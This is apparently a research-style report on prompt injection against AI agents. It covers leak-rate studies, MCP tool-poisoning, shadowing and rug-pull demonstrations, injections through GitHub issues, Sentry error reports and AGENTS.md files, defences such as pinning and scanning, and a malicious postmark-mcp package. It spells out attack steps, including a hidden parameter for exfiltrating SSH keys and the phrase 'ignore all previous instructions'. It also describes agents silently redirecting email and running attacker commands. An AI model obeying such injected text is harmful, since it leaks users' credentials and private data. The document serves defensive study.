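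The agent in that study had to summarise a web page. Its context also held a canary session token and a policy that allowed it to send the token to only one trusted host and never to show it to the user. The agent took a single step, either posting data to an address or finishing with a message, and the tools only recorded what it tried to do. For each attack, the researchers ran the agent on a clean page and a matching poisoned page. They counted a success only if the agent leaked the token on the poisoned page but not on the clean one, so an agent that leaked the token anyway did not inflate the results.

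The ten classes of attack in the first set had fairly obvious aims. They included direct commands, instructions hidden in the page's code, fake policy notices, encoded text and false claims of urgency. GPT-4o leaked the token in none of its 200 trials.

The second set of pages was designed to cause the same leak but presented sending the token as a routine step. Some pages made the token look like a normal part of a legitimate request, such as a value for authentication, an integrity check or a configuration setting. Others gave a destination whose name resembled the trusted host's. With this set, GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of trials.

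| Model | Overt attacks succeeded | Reframed attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the others are small models from about the same period, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent would leak a token. The study is more useful as evidence that a model can get a perfect score on one set of attacks and do badly on another set with the same goal.

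Leak rates varied widely around the 40% average. GPT-4o leaked the token every time the page presented it as an integrity check or a configuration value, but never when the page presented it as an authentication value. GPT-4o-mini leaked it in 85% of the authentication trials and none of the configuration trials. The average also includes a baseline page with no reframing, on which neither model leaked anything. Without the baseline, GPT-4o's rate is about 46%.

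The agents' outputs are consistent with a failure to recognise the leak. In one run, GPT-4o described a look-alike address as the trusted one. In another, it attached the token to its summary without comment, as though the token were a checksum.

#### An attacker's best of several tries

Small changes in wording mattered nearly as much as the choice of framing. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of the integrity-check page and ran each one ten times on GPT-4o. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. Five paraphrases of the configuration page averaged 14%, even though the original had worked every time. A benchmark with one fixed wording per attack could therefore give very different results depending on the wording chosen.

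The mean is also a poor guide to the risk, because an attacker can try several wordings and needs only one to work. The researchers calculated that an attacker choosing at random from the five integrity-check paraphrases would succeed 52% of the time with one wording, 82% with two, 96% with three and 100% with four.

Those figures fit a set of five wordings in which two always work, one works 60% of the time and two never work. An attacker who tries two of them can choose among ten pairs. Seven pairs include a wording that always works. Two combine the 60% wording with one that never works, so they fail 40% of the time, and one pair consists of the two that never work. The average chance of failure is (0.4 + 0.4 + 1) / 10, or 18%. With three wordings, only one of the ten possible combinations leaves out both wordings that always work, and it fails 40% of the time, so the average chance of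 failure is 4%.

If all five wordings had worked 52% of the time, the attacker's chance of success with three tries would have been 89%. The variation between wordings helps the attacker, because a second wording may succeed where the first had almost no chance. But the 96% depends on these five paraphrases and on starting from a page that already worked.

Writing a new framing from scratch was much harder than building on one that already worked. The researchers wrote 13 new framings and ran each ten times on GPT-4o, and none of the 130 trials leaked. But when they put some of the same ideas into the successful integrity-check page, 25% of trials leaked. One working example therefore helps an attacker greatly, and others can copy it once it circulates. The researchers wrote these framings by hand, and an automated search might find new ones more easily.

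GPT-4o also leaked nothing when the injected text called the token a credential, even in the page that otherwise succeeded. This fits Ye and colleagues' distinction between recognising that text comes from an untrusted source and recognising the signs of a familiar attack. A model that relies on familiar signs may protect a string labelled as a password but leak the same string under another label.

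#### Removing the confidentiality policy

The researchers removed GPT-4o's confidentiality policy and repeated the tests to check whether the reframed pages worked by getting the model to disregard it. The reframed attacks still worked without the policy, succeeding in 38.1% of trials, compared with 31.9% with it. The success rate of the overt attacks remained at 0%.

The difference is 10 trials out of 160, which is less than the variation between runs: two runs with the policy in place and identical settings produced 51 and 64 leaks. The policy therefore seems to have had little effect, and removing it did not make the overt attacks more successful. GPT-4o apparently ignored the overt attacks because, unlike the reframed instructions it followed, it did not treat them as part of its task. The result applies to this policy, which prohibited disclosure in general terms, and more explicit wording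 did change the outcome.

#### ChatGPT

The researchers also tried some of the reframed pages on ChatGPT, using their own account and a fake secret. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 trials, although GPT-4o had leaked up to 100% of the time on the same attacks when the researchers used it through OpenAI's API.

ChatGPT did well here, but it is hard to know why. The product may have used a different model, stricter standing instructions or a filter on web pages. The test was also easier to pass because the researchers had not connected any tools that could send the secret elsewhere, so it could leak only through ChatGPT's reply. With 48 trials, the true leak rate could be as high as about 7%. The test does show that a bare model's leak rate can be a poor estimate of the leak rate of a product built around a model.

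### Will more capable models solve the problem?

GPT-4o resisted overt attacks better than the smaller models did, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4o. It is reasonable to ask whether injection will stop being a serious problem as models improve. For that to happen without other restrictions on agents, four things would have to be true:

1. More capable models resist injection better.
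2. Their resistance extends to attacks that their developers have not tested.
3. People run their agents on these models.
4. The remaining failures are rare enough that an attacker with many tries still seldom succeeds.

**More capable models generally resist injection better.** Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026), citing an earlier card, reports that adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's behaviour, succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 0.41% of coding tests, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

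Progress has been uneven, however. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, the model, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result to date on an outside benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. But its results on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two earlier models.

Models of similar capability can also differ considerably in how well they resist prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one very strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases and 100 attempts succeeded in 63%, while success rates against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. The three models were competitors at the time, which suggests that resistance depends heavily on how much a developer trains for it, and not on general capability alone.

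**The evidence that resistance extends to attacks developers have not tested is much weaker.** The attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 0% to 40% when the same request took a different form, and for most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested, it rose from 0–2% to at least 56%. GPT-5 was among them, so the problem is not limited to models from 2024. However, GPT-4o resisted all 13 newly invented framings, so an attack does not work merely because it is new.

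In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its latest models scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for the tests to be informative. It therefore trained a model to look for new attacks and used it to make other models more robust. This should help because the attacks can become harder as the models improve, but it only trains models against the attacks that the automated attacker finds.

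OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 also show that resistance to one kind of injection does not guarantee resistance to another. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, which try to override the instruction hierarchy, but only 97.13% of indirect ones. The second figure matters more for an email agent, and the 2.87% failure rate it implies is hundreds of times the rate for direct attacks. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German consultancy ctsd, gives failure rates for indirect attacks of 8.5% for that model and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5.

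Comparisons with Google are harder because it had published no injection results when VentureBeat reviewed the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.x. Anthropic had published results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and OpenAI for connectors, which link the model to outside services. Without figures from Google, customers can't check whether Gemini is less safe.

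The figures above don't cover the newest models, which may well do better. In November, Anthropic released the models described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI released those described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Improvements in the best models protect only the agents that use them. Some people will use those models, but small models are cheaper, and people can run them on their own computers without sending private mail to a vendor. Four such models in *The Framing Gap* leaked the token in 27.5–86.2% of the reframed trials. Newer small models can be much more resistant, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was in Rashidi's tests.

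The hardest requirement to meet is probably that an attacker with many tries still seldom succeeds. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. A 63% rate is far from safe, though it would have been above 99% if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success. It was lower presumably because some situations are much harder to attack than others.

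The results for Claude Opus 4.6 depended strongly on the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result shows that very high resistance is possible in some settings, but an agent that reads email from strangers may be less resistant because the attacker has more control over the content and the agent has legitimate reasons to send messages.

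Attack success rates in tests don't translate directly into real ones, since benchmark attacks are often stronger than what most criminals would write. But an attacker can easily email different wordings to one person or the same wording to thousands, and the recipients may never notice the failed attempts. Brodt and colleagues point out that a single poisoned web page or document can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it. An attack that works only 1% of the time would be expected to succeed about ten times against 1,000 agents, and each success could expose a working credential.

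## Injecting tool calls through MCP tool descriptions and results

An agent that uses MCP receives tool definitions from its servers before the user asks for anything, and a result after each tool call. Both go into the model's context, so an attacker who controls either can try to make the model call a tool the user did not ask for.

An attacker who runs an MCP server, or has taken one over, can create a poisoned definition by writing instructions into a tool's description. An injected result comes from an uncompromised server that returns text an attacker wrote, such as an email or a bug report. The malicious email in the previous section was an injected result. Poisoned definitions affect only agents that load tools from other people.

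### How a poisoned definition works

A model can follow instructions in a tool's description without calling the tool. The host loads the definitions from every connected server, so the model reads a weather tool's description even when the user has asked about email. If that description contains a false rule about sending email, the model may apply the rule the next time it calls Gmail's `send_message`. The user sees only a call to a tool they trust.

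MCP's separation of servers does not prevent this kind of interference, because the weather server only has to get the model to put the attacker's address in the Gmail call, which it can do without reading anything.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave tool poisoning its name on 1 April 2025 and demonstrated it on Cursor, a popular coding application. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, wrote an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool also had a third parameter, for text. Hidden instructions in the description asked the model to fill this parameter with the contents of two files: Cursor's MCP configuration, which often holds credentials for other servers, and the user's private SSH key, which can give access to remote machines. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files and made a call of roughly this form:

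```json
{
  "name": "add",
  "arguments": {
    "a": 2,
    "b": 3,
    "sidenote": "[contents of the two files]"
  }
}
```

A server normally receives only the parts of a conversation that the model writes into the tool's arguments, and a remote server cannot read files on the user's computer. An attacker can add a text parameter with a harmless name to give the model a place to put conversation text and file contents. The tool in the demonstration still returned the correct sum, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog simplified the arguments and did not show the key even in the expanded view.

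Invariant Labs then connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a malicious one that again had a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description gave a false technical reason for sending all email to the attacker's address. The agent sent the user's emails there even when the user had specified another recipient. Its replies did not mention the change, which was visible only in the arguments of the call to the trusted email tool. Invariant Labs called this shadowing. The attacker would have received any password in those emails, even if the agent had not opened any files.

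Invariant Labs also warned of a "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Ordinary software packages have the same problem, since a later version of a trusted package can be malicious. But a changed tool description can affect the agent even if the program behind the tool stays the same, so reviewing the program would not reveal the change.

### The WhatsApp demonstrations

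Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a changed definition with shadowing. The attack ran as follows:

1. The user connects an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server, which can list chats and send messages, and to the attacker's server, which offers a random fact of the day.
2. The attacker's server supplies a harmless description, and the user approves the tool.
3. The second time the server starts, it supplies a different description with instructions about the WhatsApp tools. The application does not ask for approval again.
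4. The user asks the agent to send a WhatsApp message. The model calls the trusted `send_message` tool, but enters the attacker's phone number as the recipient and adds the chat history already in its context to the message.
5. The WhatsApp server sends the message.

The agent sent the data through WhatsApp itself and never called the attacker's tool, so a sandbox around the malicious server would not have stopped the leak. A network monitor would have shown only traffic to a service the user had chosen to connect. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the agent could read the decrypted messages and sent them in a new message.

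Cursor displayed an approval dialog for the `send_message` call, but it was easy to misread. The dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, which a user who relies on a contact list might not recognise as wrong. The message looked like a two-letter greeting because the chat history was further along the same line, outside the visible part of the box, and the interface hid the scrollbar. A careful user could have scrolled right and found it, but few people would think to scroll through a message that looked so short.

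The attack is also hard to investigate because the server changes the tool description after a delay. Invariant Labs pointed out that an attacker could activate the malicious description only briefly, or only for certain users. Anyone who inspected the server at another time or as a different user would find the harmless version.

On 9 April, Invariant Labs added a variant that worked without a malicious server. The attacker, who needed only the user's phone number, sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent called `list_chats`, the result included the message, and the agent then leaked the user's contacts through `send_message`.

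The researchers found this version somewhat harder. Their original wording did not work, and they had to adapt it to look like part of the tool's output. They suggested that developers may train models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, or that results may be less prominent in the context. Invariant Labs reported no success rates for either version, so the demonstrations show that the attacks were possible in April 2025 but not how reliable they were.

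### A changed definition in a company workflow

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (30 June 2026) describes how a similar attack could work in a company's finance department. The department builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, to answer questions about supplier invoices. The agent has access to a database of approved suppliers, an Outlook connector and an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves the outside server, but nobody separately reviews its security.

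A developer then updates the outside server. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but its description now contains instructions to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and include a summary of them in the next request. The description presents this as a requirement for fraud checks. If the company's settings don't require reapproval, the change takes effect immediately. The next time an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary to the server along with the bank details. The server returns a normal-looking answer and passes the invoice summary to the attacker.

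This example is a useful test for defences because the agent stays within its permissions. It queries the database with the analyst's access rights and sends the data to an approved server, so a destination allow-list would let the invoices through. A check on what the agent sends might catch them, since verifying bank details does not require 30 invoices.

Microsoft recommends inspecting tool arguments for sensitive data, reviewing changed tool descriptions as carefully as changes to an agent's standing instructions, and asking a person to approve high-impact actions. It sells products for most of these measures. It also wrote that the techniques had appeared in 2026 against a growing range of company agents, but it named no victim and gave no success rate. The example therefore illustrates the risk but gives little idea of how common such attacks are.

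### How often poisoned definitions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of poisoned definitions. The researchers collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, used language models to write malicious tools to go with them, and checked each malicious tool by hand. This produced 1,348 test cases. In each case, they put the malicious tool's description in the model's context with the server's legitimate tools, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tools it tried to call.

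The malicious descriptions aimed to make the model misuse a legitimate tool in one of three ways:

- **Hijacking a direct request.** The user asks for something the malicious tool appears to offer, such as the time, and the model reads a private key instead.
- **Hijacking a related request.** The user asks for something else, such as a new file, and the model first reads a private key as a supposed security check.
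- **Tampering with a parameter.** The model calls the tool that the user wanted, but with a changed argument, such as the attacker's email address.

The attack succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average across 20 model settings. The rate was highest for o1-mini, at 72.8%, and was 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Parameter tampering worked best, at 46.7%, compared with 36.7% for hijacking a direct request and 26.7% for hijacking a related one. Changing the recipient of an email is parameter tampering, so this result is a concern for email agents. The model still makes the call the user asked for, with only one argument changed.

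Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results for the Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a written reasoning stage, support part of this conclusion.

| Model | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
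| Qwen3 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made every model more vulnerable, by 22 to 35 percentage points. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is much weaker, since the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones specifically to resist injection. The results are therefore a poor basis for predicting that future models will be more vulnerable.

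The models almost never recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the malicious instructions and done what the user asked. In 18.9% of failures, however, the model called the malicious tool. Wang and colleagues counted these as failures because the attack was meant to work through legitimate tools. If the conversation contains a credential, calling the malicious tool could harm the user as much as a successful attack.

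The success rate overstates the danger in another respect, because it counts the model's attempted calls, including those that read a private key without sending it anywhere. The attacker would still need a way to get the key out, such as an extra parameter or a message.

#### Wording that works in one place may fail in another

Wang and colleagues also moved malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that places them in tool results, into tool descriptions. On Qwen3 8B with reasoning, these instructions had a success rate of 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for those written for MCPTox. The researchers suggest that the InjecAgent instructions failed because they didn't say when to act. A model may treat a command in a new result as needing an immediate response, but it reads a tool description among many others, before it has anything to do.

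They also argue that tool results are more prominent than descriptions because the results arrive last. Invariant Labs suggested the opposite after its WhatsApp test. Both teams had trouble when they moved an attack out of the position they had written it for. The simplest explanation is that an attack's wording has to suit its position, and neither test establishes which position is more dangerous. A low success rate for injected results is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist poisoned definitions.

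Overt language had mixed effects too. Tagging the malicious instructions as important raised the average success rate by only 2.0 percentage points, and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet it cut the success rate of parameter tampering from 47.7% to 6.4%. But an even more conspicuous command, to ignore all previous instructions, raised that model's rate to 53.7%. The model had apparently learned to resist some familiar forms of attack, but not conspicuous commands in general.

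#### Descriptions trained to collect the conversation

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested tool descriptions that contain no obvious command. The malicious tool appears to need the conversation to work properly, so the model supplies it as an argument. The attack succeeds only if the model chooses the tool and puts the right material in the argument.

The researchers trained a small language model to write such tools. It proposed names and descriptions, which they tested on an agent with simulated users. A proposal scored 0 if the agent did not choose the tool, and between 1 and 2 if it did, depending on how completely the argument reproduced the user's context. Training favoured the kinds of description that scored well. The researchers used 800 simulated users for training and separate ones for testing.

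With Qwen3 8B, the model used in training, the agent chose the malicious tool in 89% of tests aimed at the conversation history. When it did, the argument's similarity to the history averaged 0.85, where 1 is an exact copy. ToolHijacker, an earlier attack designed only to get a tool chosen, did so in 83% of tests, but its similarity score was only 0.54. Getting the model to choose a tool and getting it to pass along the conversation are therefore partly separate problems for an attacker.

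The descriptions also worked on models that weren't used in the training. GPT-5.1 chose the malicious tool in 67% of the tests aimed at conversation history, and its arguments scored 0.91. In a separate test on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases and sent it most of the history in those cases.

The lower rate on Claude Code may partly reflect a more resistant model. But the agent also had 20 tools to choose from, and Jia and colleagues found in another test that the attack became less effective as the number of legitimate tools grew. A rate of 22% is still high for a product that many developers use and that the attacker had never trained against. However, the attack requires someone to install the malicious tool first, and in the test it was already installed.

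Jia and colleagues tried to extract user requests, conversation histories and lists of tools, but did not plant credentials. The attacker would presumably have received any password the user had pasted into the conversation, but not a reset link that the agent had yet to find in the mailbox, because the agent usually called the malicious tool first and then stopped. The researchers leave the theft of earlier tool results to future work.

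### Instructions in an honest server's results

A user who installs only trustworthy servers avoids poisoned tool definitions but can still receive injected instructions in tool results, because many of these servers are built to fetch text that strangers can write.

#### The GitHub issue

GitHub, the main website for sharing code, hosts public repositories, which anyone can read, and private ones. Anyone can normally report a problem with a public repository by opening an issue. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) used such an issue to leak private data through GitHub's official MCP server.

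The researchers put malicious instructions in an issue on a test user's public repository, then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the instructions, fetched information from the user's private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

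The agent leaked personal data here, but it could have leaked a credential from one of those private repositories the same way. It wrote to a place where coding agents normally write, and it used the user's own GitHub access throughout. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the attack, because the agent could not have read a private repository after opening the public one. It would also prevent some legitimate work, such as updating two related projects together. That seems a minor limitation for an agent that mainly answers public bug reports.

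#### The Sentry error report

The Sentry case had more serious consequences for credentials because the agent ran the attacker's code. Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps. Developers include a public key in a website's code so that visitors' browsers can send reports. Sentry considers the key safe to publish because it can only be used to submit reports, but anyone can copy it and submit a false report.

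Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes fake error reports containing text that looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix open Sentry issues, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the recommended command. The command ran a package controlled by the attacker, with the developer's permissions. Such a package could access AWS keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials on the machine and send them out without any further decision by the model.

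Tenet Security, which sells protection for agents, found 2,388 organisations that were exposed to the attack and saw more than 100 agents act on the false reports. The larger figure is weak evidence of how many agents in those organisations would have complied. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports a success rate of 85% in controlled tests on agents including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The agents ran the code even when their instructions warned them to ignore untrusted data.

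This rate is far higher than the injection rates Anthropic has published for coding, some of which are below 1%. The models and attacks were different, but the user's request probably also mattered. Someone who asks an agent to fix an error wants it to act on the error report, and running a suggested command is a common way to do that. The agent had to judge whether the suggestion came from Sentry or from a stranger, but the server returned text from both in the same form.

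According to The Next Web, Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. An attacker could presumably avoid that filter by changing the wording. Sentry cannot easily distinguish false reports from real ones, because any visitor's browser can submit either, but it could label the parts of a report that came from outside and keep its own advice in a separate field that submitted text cannot fill. Models might still ignore the label, but software around the model could use it to block commands that came from an outside report.

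#### The planted AGENTS.md file

Injected text can also introduce a poisoned tool definition. An AGENTS.md file holds a software project's instructions for coding agents, such as how to run its tests. In a case from October 2026, a planted AGENTS.md file registered a hostile MCP server. An attacker who does this doesn't need to persuade the user to install anything, and the server's tool definitions may remain in the agent's context after the agent has finished with the project.

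An AGENTS.md file is harder to defend against than a bug report because it is supposed to contain instructions. Even a model that could tell instructions from data perfectly might follow it, so it is more useful to ask what the file should be allowed to change. A project can reasonably specify how to run its tests, but adding a server affects everything else the agent can reach. An application could let only the user add servers and keep the server list where the agent cannot edit it.

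### Is this a flaw in MCP?

Invariant Labs called MCP's trust in tool descriptions a "fundamental flaw" that needs fixing in the protocol, servers and clients. The opposing view is that MCP merely gives attackers another way to exploit an older weakness in any agent that combines tools with untrusted text. Tenet Security takes roughly this position on the Sentry case, which it attributes to a limitation of the models themselves.

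The opposing view is clearly right about injected results, because an agent that read the same GitHub issue through a web browser or a command-line program would face the same instructions and could leak the same data. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Willison, 2025) calls the case an example of the lethal trifecta, since GitHub's server meets all three conditions on its own. Invariant Labs itself wrote that the case was not a flaw in the server's code and that GitHub could not fix it alone.

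Poisoned tool definitions too would exist without MCP, because any system that loads tool descriptions from third parties lets those parties send text to the model. They are harder to prevent because a description has to influence the model to be useful. The MCP specification therefore can't rule out that influence the way it rules out relying on an untrusted server's hints.

Several conditions that made the Invariant Labs attacks effective were avoidable. Users could not easily see the full tool description, the application accepted a changed description without asking, and the confirmation dialogs hid the tool call's arguments. Applications can fix all three problems, and a protocol can require them to. MCP has also made it normal to connect servers from many different authors to one agent, which allows a fact-of-the-day tool to interfere with the agent's use of WhatsApp.

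It therefore makes sense to hold MCP and the applications that use it responsible for how they handle tool definitions, but not for the model's tendency to follow injected text. Better handling of definitions could stop the changed description in the first WhatsApp attack, but not the message in the second.

### Pinning and comparing definitions

Pinning means recording the tool definition the user approved and refusing to use a different one without new approval. The client can store a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. Each time the server supplies its definitions, the client recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. Invariant Labs recommended this in its first notification.

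The comparison detects every change in the text it covers, so it would have caught the second description in the WhatsApp attack and the update in Microsoft's example. It has to cover the whole definition, including parameter names and descriptions, since instructions can be in any part of it. It should also run in the user's own application, because a central registry that checks servers might receive the harmless version while the attacker sends the malicious one to selected users.

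Detecting a change to a tool description is much easier than deciding whether the change is harmful. Server authors regularly revise descriptions for good reasons, and users who are often asked to approve changes will probably start accepting them without reading. It would help to show only the words that have changed, or to have an administrator approve changes for a whole company. Microsoft advises reviewing description changes on critical agents the same way as changes to the agents' standing instructions. This seems right, although few individual users will do it.

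Pinning does not help if the description was malicious when the user first approved it, as in the adding-numbers demonstrations. It also does not reveal a change in the server's code, which can steal data while the tool's definition stays the same.

### Scanning descriptions

Scanners check a tool's description for signs of an attack before the agent reads it. Many look for commands that don't belong in documentation, which should catch crude attacks. Jia and colleagues tested four detectors on 200 of their trained descriptions for each type of context, along with 200 harmless ones. The detectors missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious descriptions. One detector, Ant Group's MCPScan, missed all of them even though it was built specifically for MCP tools. The false alarm rate was at most 2%.

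These descriptions are hard to identify as malicious from the text alone, because they present the conversation as an ordinary input. Some legitimate tools need a full account of what the user wants, and their descriptions would look much the same. A scanner might do better to flag any tool that takes the whole conversation as input and let the user decide, without trying to determine whether the author is malicious.

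Developers can also train the agent's model to resist malicious descriptions. Jia and colleagues tested three models trained this way, all based on Llama 3 8B. With StruQ and SecAlign, the agent chose the malicious tool in 6% of the conversation-history tests, down from 67%. The third model, Meta-SecAlign, gave no protection.

The paper attributes the improvement mainly to the models becoming worse at using tools. That seems too harsh, especially for SecAlign. Without an attack, the SecAlign model chose the correct tool 17% of the time, compared with 18% for the original model, although the quality of its arguments fell from 3.55 to 2.57 out of 10. More importantly, the original model was already very poor at choosing tools, so the test is weak evidence of whether the same training would work on a model people would want to use.

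### Checking descriptions against code

A description that contains hidden instructions usually doesn't match what the tool's code does. For example, a description might ask for a private key when the code only adds two numbers. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, November 2026) uses this mismatch to detect poisoned tools. A language model summarises the tool's code, then compares the summary with the description and flags anything in the description that the code does not support.

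The method was tested on 503 tools, 377 with poisoned descriptions and 126 harmless. The table compares it with methods that read only the description.

| Method | Poisoned tools missed | Harmless tools flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with code (Qwen3 14B) | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| PromptArmor | 60.7% | 1.6% |
| DataSentinel, small version | 65.3% | 14.3% |
| DataSentinel, large version | 75.1% | 0.8% |
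| Asking Qwen3 8B whether the description is malicious | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Filter for unusual text | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Comparing descriptions with code gave by far the best balance. Its accuracy was 93.8%, although flagging every tool would have scored 75% because most of the tools in the test were poisoned. In their error analysis, Song and colleagues report slightly different counts, with 16 poisoned tools missed (4.2%) and 15 false alarms. In two of the missed cases, the malicious instructions kept the checking model from returning a usable answer.

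False alarms would be a serious problem in a large collection of tools, where most are presumably harmless. Suppose 100 tools out of 10,000 are poisoned. At the rates in the table, the check would catch about 97 of them and flag about 1,257 harmless ones, or about 13 false alarms for every real detection. The false alarm rate might be lower in practice, because 14 of the 15 false alarms that the researchers examined involved simplified test programs that did less than their descriptions promised. Running the check only on new tools and on definitions that pinning shows have changed would also reduce the work.

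Results depended heavily on which model did the checking. Qwen3 8B missed 7.4% of the poisoned tools and flagged 9.5% of the harmless ones, nearly as good as the larger version. Mistral 7B missed 56.2% of the poisoned tools, and Vicuna 7B, an older model, caught only 7 of the 377 poisoned tools. Song and colleagues did not test the strongest current models, which might well do better.

The method's most important limitation is that it needs the server's source code. Users can often inspect the code of a server that runs on their own computer, but a remote server supplies only its tool definitions and results. Even if the operator publishes some code, users can't easily confirm that the server is running it.

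Song and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the description but not the code, as when someone tampers with an honest project's documentation. An attacker who writes the whole server can make the description and code match. For instance, a tool's description could openly ask for the conversation, and its code could process it. Comparing the two would show no mismatch, even if the code also kept a copy for the attacker.

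Checking definitions would not have prevented the GitHub or Sentry attacks, because the definitions in those cases were benign and had not changed. A scanner can also examine results, but then it has to judge every email, issue and error report the agent reads, and many of these contain legitimate requests. For an email agent, checking definitions is still worthwhile because it makes it harder for a minor tool to redirect the user's mail, but it does not protect the agent from malicious instructions in the emails it reads.

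## MCP servers that steal or expose credentials in their own code

An MCP server's own code can leak credentials even if the agent's model ignores every injected instruction. The server often holds a credential for an outside service, and a local server can usually read the user's files too. Its author may have written it to steal credentials, or left a flaw that lets someone else steal them.

### postmark-mcp

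Companies use Postmark to send automated email, such as password resets and invoices. Postmark maintained an MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. In 2025, someone else published a package there under the same name, postmark-mcp. Koi, a security company whose monitoring software flagged the package, reports that the publisher had copied Postmark's code.

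Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of the postmark-mcp package worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every outgoing email to an outside address. Version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. Postmark's *Security Alert* gives the same account of the versions and says the company had nothing to do with the package.

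Koi asked the publisher for an explanation and got no reply. The publisher then deleted the package from npm, which prevented new installations, but existing copies kept sending email to the outside address until their users removed them. OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared.

Koi based its damage estimate on 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that 20% of these were in active use, each at a different organisation, or about 300 organisations in all. If each one sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the publisher would have received 3,000 to 15,000 a day. Koi described this estimate as guesswork.

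ThaiCERT puts total downloads at about 1,643, so Koi's weekly figure covers nearly all of them. Applying the 20% assumption to ThaiCERT's total gives 329, which is close to Koi's 300. The true number of victims is probably lower than 300, because some organisations probably downloaded the package more than once and others may have kept a clean version. However, the 20% assumption could be too high or too low.

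#### Why a prompt filter could not have stopped it

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a temporary password to a new colleague. The model calls the server's sending tool with the correct recipient, subject and body. The server adds the blind copy and passes the email to Postmark, which delivers it to both addresses. The server then reports success, and the model correctly tells the user that the email was sent.

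The extra address existed only in the server's code and in its request to Postmark, neither of which reaches the model, so a prompt filter would have found no hostile instructions in the model's input. For the same reason, an approval dialog would have shown a correct tool call. Pinning the tool's definition would not have helped either, because the definition did not have to change.

Even a firewall that allowed the server to contact only Postmark would not have stopped the theft, because Postmark delivered the stolen copies. Pinning the package's version would have protected anyone already using a clean one, as long as someone reviewed the new code before updating. Koi advised users to search Postmark's delivery logs for the outside address, which could reveal the theft.

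### How well scanners detect malicious code

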